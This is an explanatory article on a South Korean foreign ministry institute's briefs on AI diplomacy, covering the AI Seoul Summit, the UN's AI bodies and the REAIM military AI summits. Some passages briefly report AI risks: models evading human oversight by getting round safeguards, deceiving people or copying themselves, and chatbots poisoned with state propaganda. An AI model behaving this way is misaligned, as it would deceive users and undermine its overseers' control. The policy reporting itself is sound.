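# IFANS Focus: a South Korean foreign ministry institute's briefs on AI diplomacy

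## The institute, its ministry and how the briefs are made

The Institute of Foreign Affairs and National Security (IFANS) in Seoul publishes IFANS Focus, a series of short briefs on current international questions, in Korean and English. IFANS researches foreign policy within the Korea National Diplomatic Academy (KNDA), which is part of South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) and also trains the country's diplomats. A handful of the institute's briefs cover AI diplomacy, a state's dealings with other states over AI rules, summits, alliances and technology cooperation. Much of this diplomacy concerns AI governance, which means the laws, standards, voluntary commitments and institutions that direct how people develop and use AI.

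South Korea started REAIM, the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, with the Netherlands in 2023, and held the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. Briefs from an institute inside its foreign ministry attract readers who want to know the government's views. How much these readers can learn depends on who writes the briefs and whom the writers work under.

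### A research institute inside a ministry

According to the *History* published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government set up a training school for diplomats in June 1963, answerable directly to the foreign minister, and reorganised it in January 1965 as the Research Institute of Foreign Affairs. It took the name IFANS at the end of 1976. The ministry says IFANS "became" KNDA in 2012, but KNDA lists IFANS as one of its own parts, beside the Chancellor's office and the offices for planning and for training. The two accounts can both be right if "IFANS" meant the whole establishment before 2012 and only the research arm since.

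The Chancellor of KNDA, who holds the rank of vice minister, supervises research and teaching "under the direction of the Minister of Foreign Affairs". Below the Chancellor, the President of IFANS plans the research. As of 2024, five departments carried it out, covering national security and unification; Asia and the Pacific; America; Europe and Africa; and international economy and trade. Five centres worked alongside them on China; Japan; ASEAN and India; diplomatic history; and international law. None of the ten was dedicated to technology, so a brief on AI would normally come from someone whose post was in security, trade, law or a region.

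A Research Administration Division supervises the whole publication process. KNDA says it often puts professors and career diplomats in joint research groups, "to reconcile theory with practice". A professor at IFANS may therefore know what the ministry is planning before the public does. KNDA does not say whether anyone in the ministry has to approve a brief before it is published.

President Lee Jae Myung appointed the current Chancellor, Kim Heung-kyu, on 7 August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Lee names Ajou University professor to head state diplomatic academy* (2026). Kim came from Ajou University, where he was a professor of political science and directed the U.S.-China Policy Institute. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Appoints Professor Taeyoo Kim as Deputy Chairperson*, he had also once been a professor at IFANS, and the presidential office expects him to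 strengthen strategic research in support of the government's "national interest–centered pragmatic diplomacy". He outlined that diplomacy in his opening remarks at a forum KNDA hosted on 3 September, according to the ministry's *Outcome of Seoul Diplomacy Forum 2026 Hosted by Korea National Diplomatic Academy* (2026). The Chancellor was acting as an official when he did this, but the professors under him do not necessarily write in that capacity.

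It is less certain who heads IFANS itself in late 2026. The institute's website has carried an undated welcome, *Greetings from the IFANS Senior Executive Director*, in which Lee Moon Hee promises to support the government's drive to act as a "global pivotal state". That was the slogan of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who left office in 2025, so the greeting probably predates the present government.

Individual researchers write and sign the papers. ykl1215, an anonymous Korean blog that reposts policy papers, credits Hwang Il-do with an IFANS Focus of 15 April 2022 on North Korea's return to testing intercontinental missiles. It credits Pyo Na-ri with an IFANS paper of 29 March 2022 on what anti-Chinese feeling meant for Korean diplomacy. The institute's researchers also comment in the press under their own names. IFANS had logged 1,034 of these press items by 8 May 2025, and two people, Ban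 Kil Joo and Min Jeonghun, accounted for nine of the latest ten.

### IFANS Focus as a publication

It is unclear when the series began. Penn Libraries' *IFANS FOCUS*, the University of Pennsylvania's catalogue record for the Korean edition, lists it as a biweekly periodical, with issues from 2009 onward available online through KISS, a Korean database of academic journals. The first issue may be older. Neither KNDA's description of its organisation nor Lee's greeting gives a founding year or frequency for the series, so the catalogue's information is uncorroborated.

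The dates of its papers suggest that IFANS publishes in bursts, in response to events. The blog has IFANS papers from 29 March, 6 April and 15 April 2022. Korea University's list of research reports includes an IFANS paper on the geopolitics of Greenland from 26 January 2026 and another, on American tariff threats over the island, from three days later. These dates do not rule out a "biweekly" schedule for Focus, because most of the papers carry no series label and some may not be issues of it.

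The same list shows that the Korean version comes out first. The English version of the tariff paper followed after eight days, and that of the geopolitics paper after fifteen. The English is not always a close translation. The blog holds, in both languages, a brief on the Biden administration's national AI policy. It has no title, author or label, but it is probably an IFANS text from about April 2022, judging by the IFANS papers posted next to it. One Korean heading in it reads, in translation, "blocking outside influence over the field of AI and protecting domestic industry", where the English has "Protecting U.S. Citizens and Domestic Industries". The Korean is therefore the better text for comparing a brief's wording with a ministry statement. The English version of the AI policy brief is roughly 1,500 words long, which gives some idea of how long the briefs are.

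The annual IFANS Forecast is the easiest of the institute's other series to distinguish from Focus, because it surveys the year ahead while Focus covers a current question. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced the 2023 edition as a four-chapter book that began with the Korean Peninsula and widened to global issues, with a preface by then-Chancellor Hong Hyunik. The ministry planned to send it to government agencies, universities, research institutes and the media. It added a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own and that readers should not take them for those of IFANS or the ministry. The institute may well apply the same rule to Focus, but this disclaimer covers only the Forecast.

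IFANS lists its two remaining series, IFANS Perspectives and IFANS Study Report, without explaining them. One of the outlines it displays is for a seven-part paper on public diplomacy as a search for recognition, with a theoretical chapter, three chapters of cases and a comparison at the end. The paper is structured like an academic study and is presumably a Study Report, but this too is a guess because the listing has no series labels.

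### The usual order of a brief

A typical brief moves from an event to its consequences for Seoul. The one on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American-led economic arrangement, follows the full sequence, with sections that IFANS lists as an introduction, the background, the state of the final package, "Assessments and Implications", and "Policy Considerations". The last is the institute's usual name for a closing section on what the subject means for South Korea and what the country should do about it.

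Authors shorten the sequence freely. The brief on the 2024 summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, has only three sections:

1. Introduction
2. Key Outcomes of the 2024 G7 Summit
3. The 2024 G7 Summit and Its Implications

A year earlier, in 2023, the G7 brief had closed with "Policy Considerations for South Korea". But a brief's closing heading doesn't reliably show whether it gives advice or only analysis. The last section of the brief on Biden's AI policy is headed only "Implications", yet nearly every paragraph in it contains recommendations for the Korean government.

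### Finding the briefs on AI

Public listings lead to five texts that deal wholly or partly with AI, though the Biden brief only probably belongs in this group. IFANS's *Adversarial Attacks on AI Chatbots* (2023), on disinformation and how democracies respond to it, is the easiest to obtain in full. IFANS also shows the section headings of a brief on military AI and the REAIM summits. This brief probably dates from 2024, because its second section covers the achievements of the first summit and the themes of the second, and the entries next to it in the listing concern meetings held in mid-2024. A brief on the 2025 G7 summit, which IFANS lists in both languages, has AI in one subheading, between mineral supply chains and energy security. The most recent of the five draws lessons for economic security diplomacy from the CES technology show in Las Vegas and the World Economic Forum (WEF) in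 Davos, both held in January 2026.

| Title or subject | Date | Language | Author and series | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration's national AI policy (probably IFANS) | About April 2022 | Korean and English | Neither given | Full text, reposted by ykl1215 |
| *Adversarial Attacks on AI Chatbots: Disinformation Campaign and Response of Democracies* | 22 May 2023 | English | Neither given on the web page | Full text, as a PDF through KEI |
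| Military AI and the REAIM summits | Undated, probably 2024 | English | Neither given | Four section headings |
| The 2025 G7 summit, with AI in a subheading | 2025 | Korean and English | Neither given | Section headings |
| Advances in AI seen through CES and WEF 2026, and implications for economic security diplomacy (translated title) | 11 March 2026 | Korean | Neither given | Title and date, listed by Korea University |

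None of the five papers has a series label, so it is safest to call the first "probably an IFANS brief" and each of the others "an IFANS brief".

KNDA's *News* announced in April 2021 that KNDA had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a policy institute in Washington. KEI's *IFANS Publications* is the most convenient source for readers who don't know Korean, but it offers only eight papers, which KEI's staff selected, from February 2023 to February 2024. Only the chatbot brief is about AI. The others cover subjects such as Taiwan's presidential election, North Korean cyberattacks and aid to Ukraine. KEI gives the chatbot brief and an unrelated paper on arms exports the same date, 22 May 2023, which may be the day it posted both. IFANS keeps the copyright and asks readers to credit both the author and the institute, but they have to open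 the PDF to find the author's name.

Browsing the institute's website by subject is less useful because IFANS sorts its work under eight regions and eight issues, including US-China relations, international law and "Global Issues", but has no category for AI. Korea University files the CES and Davos brief under Europe and Russia. Searching for the Korean term for AI (인공지능) together with the institute's Korean name (외교안보연구소) is likely to work better, and it also finds briefs that don't yet have an English version.

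### How a brief can relate to government policy

A brief may explain a policy the government has adopted, recommend one it has not, or argue against what it is doing, and a single brief can do more than one of these. Judging by its Korean headings, a 2025 brief on the new South Korean government's foreign policy has a section on the government's general line and another on its likely policies, and closes with policy considerations.

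The fact that an author works at IFANS does not show whether a brief explains government policy, recommends policy or dissents from it. On Think Tanks, a directory whose entry draws on the institute's website, lists developing policy recommendations and sharing Korea's diplomatic agenda with audiences at home and abroad as tasks of IFANS. Lee's greeting includes the same two tasks. Neither source mentions criticism of the government, though the disclaimer on the Forecast leaves room for it. The ministry's own publications can also include opinions that are not the ministry's. For example, its press release on the September 2026 forum reported the opinion of So Byungchun, the president of the Korean Society of International Law, that South Korea should take a leading role in shaping norms on AI and other subjects.

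Dates are better evidence of whether a brief proposed a policy or responded to one. MOFA opened an AI Diplomacy Division on 25 February 2025 (*Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division*, 2025). A 2023 brief urging the ministry to create such a unit would have been a recommendation, but a March 2026 brief could only describe, defend or criticise the existing one. When the gap is a matter of days, the Korean edition's date should be used. If a proposal appeared in Korean a week before a government decision and in English a week after, the English date could make it look like commentary on the decision. Briefs should also be compared with the government in office on that date, which matters for anything that spans the 2025 change of president.

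A brief's wording can help when its date does not. The Biden brief's advice that the Korean government "should create a platform" for discussing AI's uses for peace implies that its author saw no adequate platform at the time. "Should continue" would have implied that one existed and that the author approved of it. Disagreement is harder to spot, because a professor in a ministry's own institute would probably express it mildly, perhaps by listing drawbacks or tasks left undone, rather than call a policy a mistake.

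Later adoption is easy to misread as evidence of a brief's influence. If the ministry does in 2025 what a brief proposed in 2023, the brief may have persuaded someone, or the professor may have heard the idea from diplomats, since the two groups work closely together. Unusual phrases are slightly better evidence. The Biden brief set aside "Trustworthy AI" as a matter of broad consensus and proposed that South Korea put forward "algorithm peace" or "digital peacekeeping" instead. A minister could have picked up "trustworthy AI" anywhere, but a later mention of "algorithm peace" would be a reason to look for a link. Even then, it would take a document or an official's account to show whether the idea began with the institute or the ministry.

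## Disinformation, the 2024 Seoul summit and global AI rules

The earliest AI brief that certainly comes from IFANS, *Adversarial Attacks on AI Chatbots*, dates from May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. KEI's web page has the brief's first two paragraphs, and the discussion of disinformation is in the PDF.

The IFANS brief opens with two paragraphs on the technology, in which the author describes the models behind ChatGPT as systems that learn the patterns of human language from vast amounts of text. The author argues that chatbots and similar tools "will likely determine the winner of the global technological race" because they will affect how people think, feel and make decisions. The author expects AI to reach its greatest potential in "humanistic intelligence", an integrated system in which people and machines work as one team, but cautions that AI does not yet think like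 a human being and that learning a human language does not show that it can.

Some of this is now out of date, because the chatbot of 2023 wrote text when a person asked for it, whereas AI agents now plan and carry out long series of steps by themselves. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the strategic communications research centre NATO StratCom COE, reports that groups of agents can run entire disinformation campaigns with minimal human oversight. All eight language models the centre tested had exploitable weaknesses. People still disagree about whether such systems think like humans, but they can be used for propaganda either way.

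The forecast about the technological race now also looks too narrow. Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February 2026 saw computing capacity and infrastructure as a growing source of geopolitical influence, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

The brief's subject has held up much better than its opening. An adversarial attack feeds a model material designed to make it misbehave. *Russian Propaganda Infects AI Chatbots*, published by the Washington policy institute CEPA, says Russia increasingly does this by overwhelming AI systems with false content. NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of information, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated false stories about Ukraine from Kremlin-backed operations about a third of the time. CEPA adds that some of the falsehoods then reach the mainstream press.

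Democracies have responded unevenly. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists four European Union laws relevant to the problem, including the Artificial Intelligence Act and the Digital Services Act, which includes a code of conduct on disinformation. But NATO StratCom COE considers current AI safety rules inadequate against deliberate misuse. South Korea is also concerned about China. Stimson Center's *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance* (2026) describes Chinese military efforts to sway South Korean opinion and interfere in elections, and urges Seoul and Washington to coordinate their response.

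In March 2024, ten months after the brief, the South Korean government took up the same subject when it co-hosted the third Summit for Democracy, on emerging technologies. Cho Tae-yul, then foreign minister, said in *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum* (2024) that the aim was to spur global action against AI-assisted disinformation and digital surveillance. Many governments were treating disinformation as a threat to democracy by then, so the overlap is not evidence that the brief influenced the ministry.

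### What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series, followed two months later. The United Kingdom had hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safety of the most advanced AI models. At the same summit, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks.

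*The AI Seoul Summit*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains how the hosts divided the work. President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session of leaders on 21 May. The next day, South Korea's science ministry and its British counterpart hosted digital ministers in Seoul. MOFA ran a parallel event at the same venue, the AI Global Forum, which Cho described as a platform for "inclusive dialogue" between governments and others with a stake in AI.

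The governments produced three documents, reproduced in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and asked for national AI frameworks that work together. They also supported the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

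An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, dealt only with the science of AI safety. In it, the same governments declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for this science. They said that cooperation between their institutes "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. This wording doesn't commit anyone to these steps.

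Twenty-seven countries and the European Union then endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is the most specific of the three about danger. Ministers recognised two ways in which an advanced model could pose severe risks:

- It could help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission.

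The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe if not mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The rest of the statement covered the other two goals. Under innovation, ministers backed AI in public services, better access to AI resources for small firms and universities, and low-power AI chips. Under inclusivity, they promised support for AI education and encouraged developing countries to join governance discussions.

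Sixteen companies made separate promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics, and China's Zhipu.ai, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to set out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

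The promise to stop is the most demanding one anyone made in Seoul, but its force depends on the thresholds, which the companies still had to define in consultation with governments and others. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that the summit's commitments were voluntary and that specific criteria for assessing safety were lacking. It also noted that South Korea's draft AI Basic Act had failed to pass before the summit. That law was in force by March 2026, when legal scholars planned a conference on what should follow it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Policy Direction After the AI Basic Act*.

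China's part in the summit is less clear. It had signed the Bletchley declaration, but the organisers invited it only to the ministers' meeting, not the leaders' session. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul, but China is not among the 27 countries listed in the published ministerial statement. A Chinese company signed the safety commitments, but the Chinese government apparently signed less in Seoul than it had at Bletchley Park.

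### Why South Korea added innovation and inclusivity

Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, told the other leaders that he was hosting the summit "to expand the scope of our discussion". Of the three goals, he said safety would protect society's well-being and preserve democracy. Innovation, through "free and open research and development", would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity would let people enjoy AI's benefits regardless of where they live or what they earn, and he considered it necessary for those benefits to reach later generations.

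The summit fitted AI into a wider digital programme that South Korea already had. Yoon reminded his audience that he had called for new digital norms at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne. In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley meeting, his government had announced a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Two of the summit's three goals were already on that list, and solidarity is close to the third.

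Cho's speech at the AI Global Forum was more open about the national interest. He called South Korea "a leading producer of both AI software and hardware" and therefore "well-placed" to play a distinctive role in global AI governance. He warned that uncoordinated initiatives would leave a "patchwork of regulations", which would complicate compliance for industry and create uncertainty about civil rights. South Korea exports technology, so it has a lot to gain from preventing this.

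Ministers also encouraged the use of low-power chips in their statement, which reflects a more specific South Korean interest. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributes the statement's vision of energy-efficient AI and semiconductors to South Korea. South Korean firms make chips, so an agenda confined to safety would have offered them less. This commercial interest helps explain why innovation mattered so much to the hosts, though it doesn't make Yoon's stated reasons insincere.

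South Korea did not impose the agenda on its partner. Yoon and Sunak promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity" in a joint newspaper article before the summit, according to Ramage's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

### The dispute over diluting safety

Critics said the extra topics weakened the series. Governments already discussed AI's economic and social effects in many forums, including the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Bletchley summit had stood out because it focused on the safety of the most advanced models. CSIS thought this criticism had "some merit". It reported that attendance was lower and press coverage somewhat lighter than at Bletchley, although it expected this of an event billed as a "mini summit".

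CSIS defended the summit by pointing out that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced that they would set up their own safety institutes, and that the statement of intent gave the growing group a basis for working together. In its account, Bletchley established the idea of a safety institute and Seoul turned it into an international effort. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* emphasised the plan to work together on risk thresholds. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that safety was "front and centre" of the agenda.

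The documents mostly support the defence. The ministerial statement has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and the statement of intent covers only safety. It is hard to find anything on safety that the governments gave up in Seoul to make room for innovation and inclusivity.

The critics have a stronger case about the summits that followed Seoul. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their 2025 summit. Because Seoul had already widened the agenda beyond safety, a later host could give safety less attention without appearing to break with precedent. France might well have done so anyway, since President Emmanuel Macron was already describing AI as a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

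### What IFANS has published on AI summits

Searches in Korean and English found no IFANS Focus issue or other IFANS brief on the AI Seoul Summit, so there is no argument from the institute to compare with the speeches of Yoon and Cho. The IFANS listing does include a brief on the summit of South Korea, Japan and China, held in Seoul less than a week later. The public listings are incomplete and may omit something the institute published on the AI Seoul Summit. Alternatively, the institute may have left the subject to others because the science ministry, rather than MOFA, hosted the ministers' meeting.

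The institute returned to civilian AI in its brief on the 2025 G7 summit in Canada, at least in a subheading that also covers critical minerals and energy security. In the IFANS outline, that subheading is listed after the conflict between Israel and Iran and the war in Ukraine. The author's view of AI is unknown.

The grouping probably reflects the summit's agenda. The joint statements listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) include one on "adopting, powering, and sharing" AI and another on securing critical mineral supply chains. In the AI statement, the G7 called for policy recommendations to help small and medium-sized firms adopt the technology, according to *G7 summit issues statements on AI, quantum technology, critical minerals* (Schofield, 2025). President Lee Jae Myung attended as a guest, and he and the other guests discussed energy security and innovation, according to the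 Prime Minister of Canada's summary. Innovation, which Yoon had placed beside safety a year earlier, was evidently prominent in Canada.

No IFANS brief has surfaced on the Paris summit of February 2025, the New Delhi summit of February 2026 or the UN's new work on AI. Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Attends India AI Impact Summit* reports that Bae, the science minister, led the delegation to New Delhi, and that the government planned to build international solidarity around AI's "social impact" and go beyond technological competition. The chatbot brief, by contrast, emphasized the technological race.

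### South Korea's position at the UN in 2026

The UN now has two linked bodies for AI that grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about risks and opportunities without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where all member states can discuss what to do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the case for the panel in New Delhi, arguing that science could make AI a "reliable engine" for development, according to UNESCO APCEIU's *Science-led Governance of AI can Help Power Sustainable Development*.

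South Korea, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United Nations Foundation held a meeting on the two bodies in New York on 5 February 2026. South Korea's ambassador, Cha Jihoon, named three principles for the UN process: complementarity, a human-centred approach based on human rights, and inclusiveness (Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea to the UN, *Amb. Cha at "Multilateral AI Diplomacy"*, 2026).

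All three have precedents in the speeches of May 2024, before South Korea changed presidents. Inclusiveness was one of Yoon's goals, and Cho named human rights among the values that should shape AI rules. Complementarity presumably means that the UN's work should fit with other initiatives instead of duplicating them, which was Cho's point when he warned about fragmentation. The mission's summary of Cha's speech mentions neither safety nor innovation, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

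On safety, the other participants wanted more standardised evaluations and more accountability from the large AI platforms, according to the United Nations Foundation. They also discussed how the scientific panel should handle uncertainty, since it could paralyse governments by claiming too little or give them false certainty by claiming too much. The recommended practice was to state disagreements between experts openly and explain the assumptions behind them.

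Developing countries' access to AI was just as prominent. Participants noted that only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa, and that systems trained in rich countries can perform poorly elsewhere. Governments told the organisers that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights, a position close to Yoon's in Seoul. But participants also identified a "major gap" because countries still had no shared safety thresholds, evaluation methods or definition of harm. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by the French summit, a year before the New York meeting.

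## Military AI and the REAIM summits

On military AI, by contrast, the institute published a brief about REAIM, a summit series whose second meeting South Korea hosted in September 2024. IFANS displays only the brief's four section headings, which show its subjects but not its arguments. The first section introduces REAIM, the second covers the "Achievements" of the first summit and the "Key Themes" of the second, the third is about present and future warfare, and the last is titled "Considerations for Establishing Norms in Military AI".

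The brief is undated, but it probably came out shortly before the Seoul summit, because it describes the summit's themes and not its results. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) had announced the themes by 1 August, more than five weeks before the summit. IFANS had listed the brief by 1 November, which is the only certain date, so it may have appeared after the summit. The author is also unknown. It could be Song Tae-eun, a professor in the institute's security department who assessed the summit in a newspaper column, *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, but this is a guess.

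### From The Hague to Seoul

South Korea and the Netherlands started REAIM because they wanted a broader discussion of military AI than existing talks offered, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. Since 2016, governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The two countries also wanted more groups involved, so they invited companies, researchers and civil society groups along with governments.

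The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates came, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). In a joint Call to Action, participants asked for the responsible use of military AI to be higher on the political agenda. Fifty-seven states agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, as reported in Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. RSIS considers the Call to Action an important first step, but a very broad one that mostly encouraged more dialogue.

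The summit also led to a Global Commission on REAIM, a group of AI scholars who were to help develop international norms.

For the second summit, held on 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea's foreign and defence ministries chose three themes: AI's effects on international peace and security, the practical application of responsible AI, and future governance. In his opening speech, then-foreign minister Cho Tae-yul summarised them as the "three A's" of assessment, application and "anchoring governance". The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, has the same three parts, so the hosts had settled its structure well before the delegates arrived.

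South Korean sources give different but compatible attendance figures for the Seoul summit. Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) gives the most exact count, 1,952 delegates from 96 countries, including 38 ministers and vice-ministers. MOFA rounds this to about 2,000 people and counts government delegations from over 90 countries. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense put the number of government officials at about 1,000, which would be roughly half of those present. The summit was about as large as the one in The Hague.

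### AI in present and future warfare

The ministers' speeches also addressed the subject of the brief's third section. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) described military AI as "emerging as our strategist, field commander, and soldiers". Kim Yong-hyun, then defence minister, called it a "double-edged sword". He expected it to make targeting more accurate and operations faster, but warned that a malfunction could make an unintended war more likely.

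The Blueprint is more specific about where AI matters most. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which reproduces the text supplied by the South Korean government, lists five uses that deserve particular attention from policymakers:

- weapons that use AI
- systems that support decisions in combat
- cyber operations
- electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's signals
- information operations, which include propaganda

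The older talks on autonomous weapons cover only the first of these. The second may be harder to regulate, because a person still gives the order to fire but may be relying on a recommendation that nobody has time to check. Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute in New York, thought the Blueprint "may not be groundbreaking". But it saw a consensus emerging in Seoul that policy debates had focused for too long on autonomous weapons and battlefield tactics, and had neglected other uses of AI and questions of strategy.

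The endorsing states also expected AI to give commanders a better understanding of a situation, help protect civilians through greater precision, and improve the verification of arms control agreements. The dangers they listed included design flaws, biased data, an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for starting a conflict.

South Korea also had a commercial interest in the subject. Korean companies exhibited military AI in the lobby of the summit hotel, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) openly says that they used the summit to promote their products to foreign visitors. The Blueprint suits a country in this position because its twelfth point is that work on responsible military AI can proceed alongside research and innovation without hampering them. Other countries with arms industries had the same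 reason to want that point, so it can't be attributed to the hosts alone.

### The norms in the Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint has 20 points and is not legally binding. Its strongest language on human control concerns nuclear weapons. The endorsing states call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends this beyond the launch. A system that analysed satellite data to detect incoming missiles would presumably count, since its output could determine whether a president retaliated. But the states did not agree to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, and did not define "control" or say which actions are "critical".

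For other weapons, the requirement is looser. The states agree that "appropriate human involvement" is necessary when armed forces develop, deploy and use AI, including measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force, but each government can decide what is appropriate. They are firmer that humans remain accountable for what military AI does, and say responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They add that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. Otherwise, it would be hard to hold anyone to account.

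The states affirm that they must develop and use military AI in accordance with the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This creates no new obligation, because these laws already applied to them. The practical addition is that they encourage legal review procedures, testing, training, national oversight and exchanges of good practice. They commit only to further discussion of most of these.

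RSIS judged the Blueprint an improvement on the Call to Action, but one that depends on countries committing resources to it. That seems right. The Blueprint is much more detailed about what responsible use involves, but a government could endorse all 20 points without changing anything about its armed forces.

### Who endorsed it

Sixty-one countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China did not, although it had supported the Call to Action the year before, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, a Reuters report. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

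The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that 30 countries attended but did not endorse the document. Subtracting the 61 endorsing countries from the 96 that attended gives 35. The figures probably differ because some of the 96 sent only researchers, companies or students, with no government delegation that could sign. With "over 90" governments present, 30 is about right.

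The foundation suggests two reasons for China's decision. The first is that Beijing wants to compete with the United States in military AI and is wary of rules that could slow it down, especially while American export restrictions limit its access to advanced chips. The second is that China prefers UN-led frameworks to those it sees as dominated by the West. More evidence supports the second reason. At the ministers' roundtable in Seoul, China pointed to its own Global Initiative for AI Governance, and two months earlier it had successfully proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The first reason is harder to reconcile with the text of the Blueprint, which would hardly have slowed anyone down.

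### A professor's column and a minister's speeches

Song's column is the nearest available substitute for the brief, because she is an IFANS professor and the full text is public. But she published it in a newspaper, Asia Business Daily, rather than in IFANS Focus or another of the institute's series. It also came out after the summit, whereas the brief probably came out before.

The brief's first heading presents REAIM as the world's first summit on the responsible military use of AI. Song likewise calls it the "first and only" international conference on the subject, and Cho called it the first forum on military AI to include both governments and others. Song and Cho also agree on the main policy points. Both see benefits as well as dangers in AI. They want to keep it from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and they want governance flexible enough to keep up with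 the technology.

Song gives more attention to countries that have little AI of their own. In the Blueprint, governments stress capacity-building, meaning helping countries acquire the knowledge and institutions to handle military AI. Song goes further, arguing that many countries cannot take part in writing the norms until the gap in knowledge narrows. Cho did not raise this in his speeches at the summit, though he did call for an "inclusive" approach. Song also takes up the Blueprint's point on data, arguing that discussions of military AI must cover the data that shape the algorithms.

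In her last paragraph, she predicts that as South Korea makes more military use of AI, it will need diplomacy on crisis management and governance, and will need other countries to find its AI policies credible. This is the closest she comes to advice, and it implies that hosting a summit on responsible AI will not be enough if South Korea's own forces appear to use AI irresponsibly.

Cho was more concrete about weapons and law. He asked for legal reviews and for mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight". He also recalled that governments had adopted the Geneva Conventions only after the world wars, and urged them to act sooner this time. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he added "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent" to the list of risks, meaning that a system might pursue something other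 than what its users wanted. Song doesn't discuss international law, and mentions human control only as a theme of the 2023 Call to Action.

Neither Cho nor Song mentions the Blueprint's sentence on human control over nuclear decisions, which Asia Business Daily put in its headline. Both also leave out China's refusal to endorse the document and the other governments that did not endorse it. Cho spoke of the "unequivocal support of more than 60 countries", and a minister closing his own summit had little reason to dwell on the rest. The omission is more revealing in Song's case. Her title refers to "challenges", but she describes only general ones, such as incomplete knowledge of the risks, and she credits the government with a success throughout. Although she was an IFANS professor writing in a newspaper, she stayed close to the ministry's position on this subject.

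### From Seoul to the UN and A Coruña

South Korea then took the subject to the UN, where the countries that had not endorsed the Blueprint also have a vote. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korean news report from the day the summit closed, said that Kenya, the Netherlands and South Korea were preparing the first UN resolution on military AI. The General Assembly adopted it before the end of the year. The South Korean foreign ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) credits South Korea with leading the effort.

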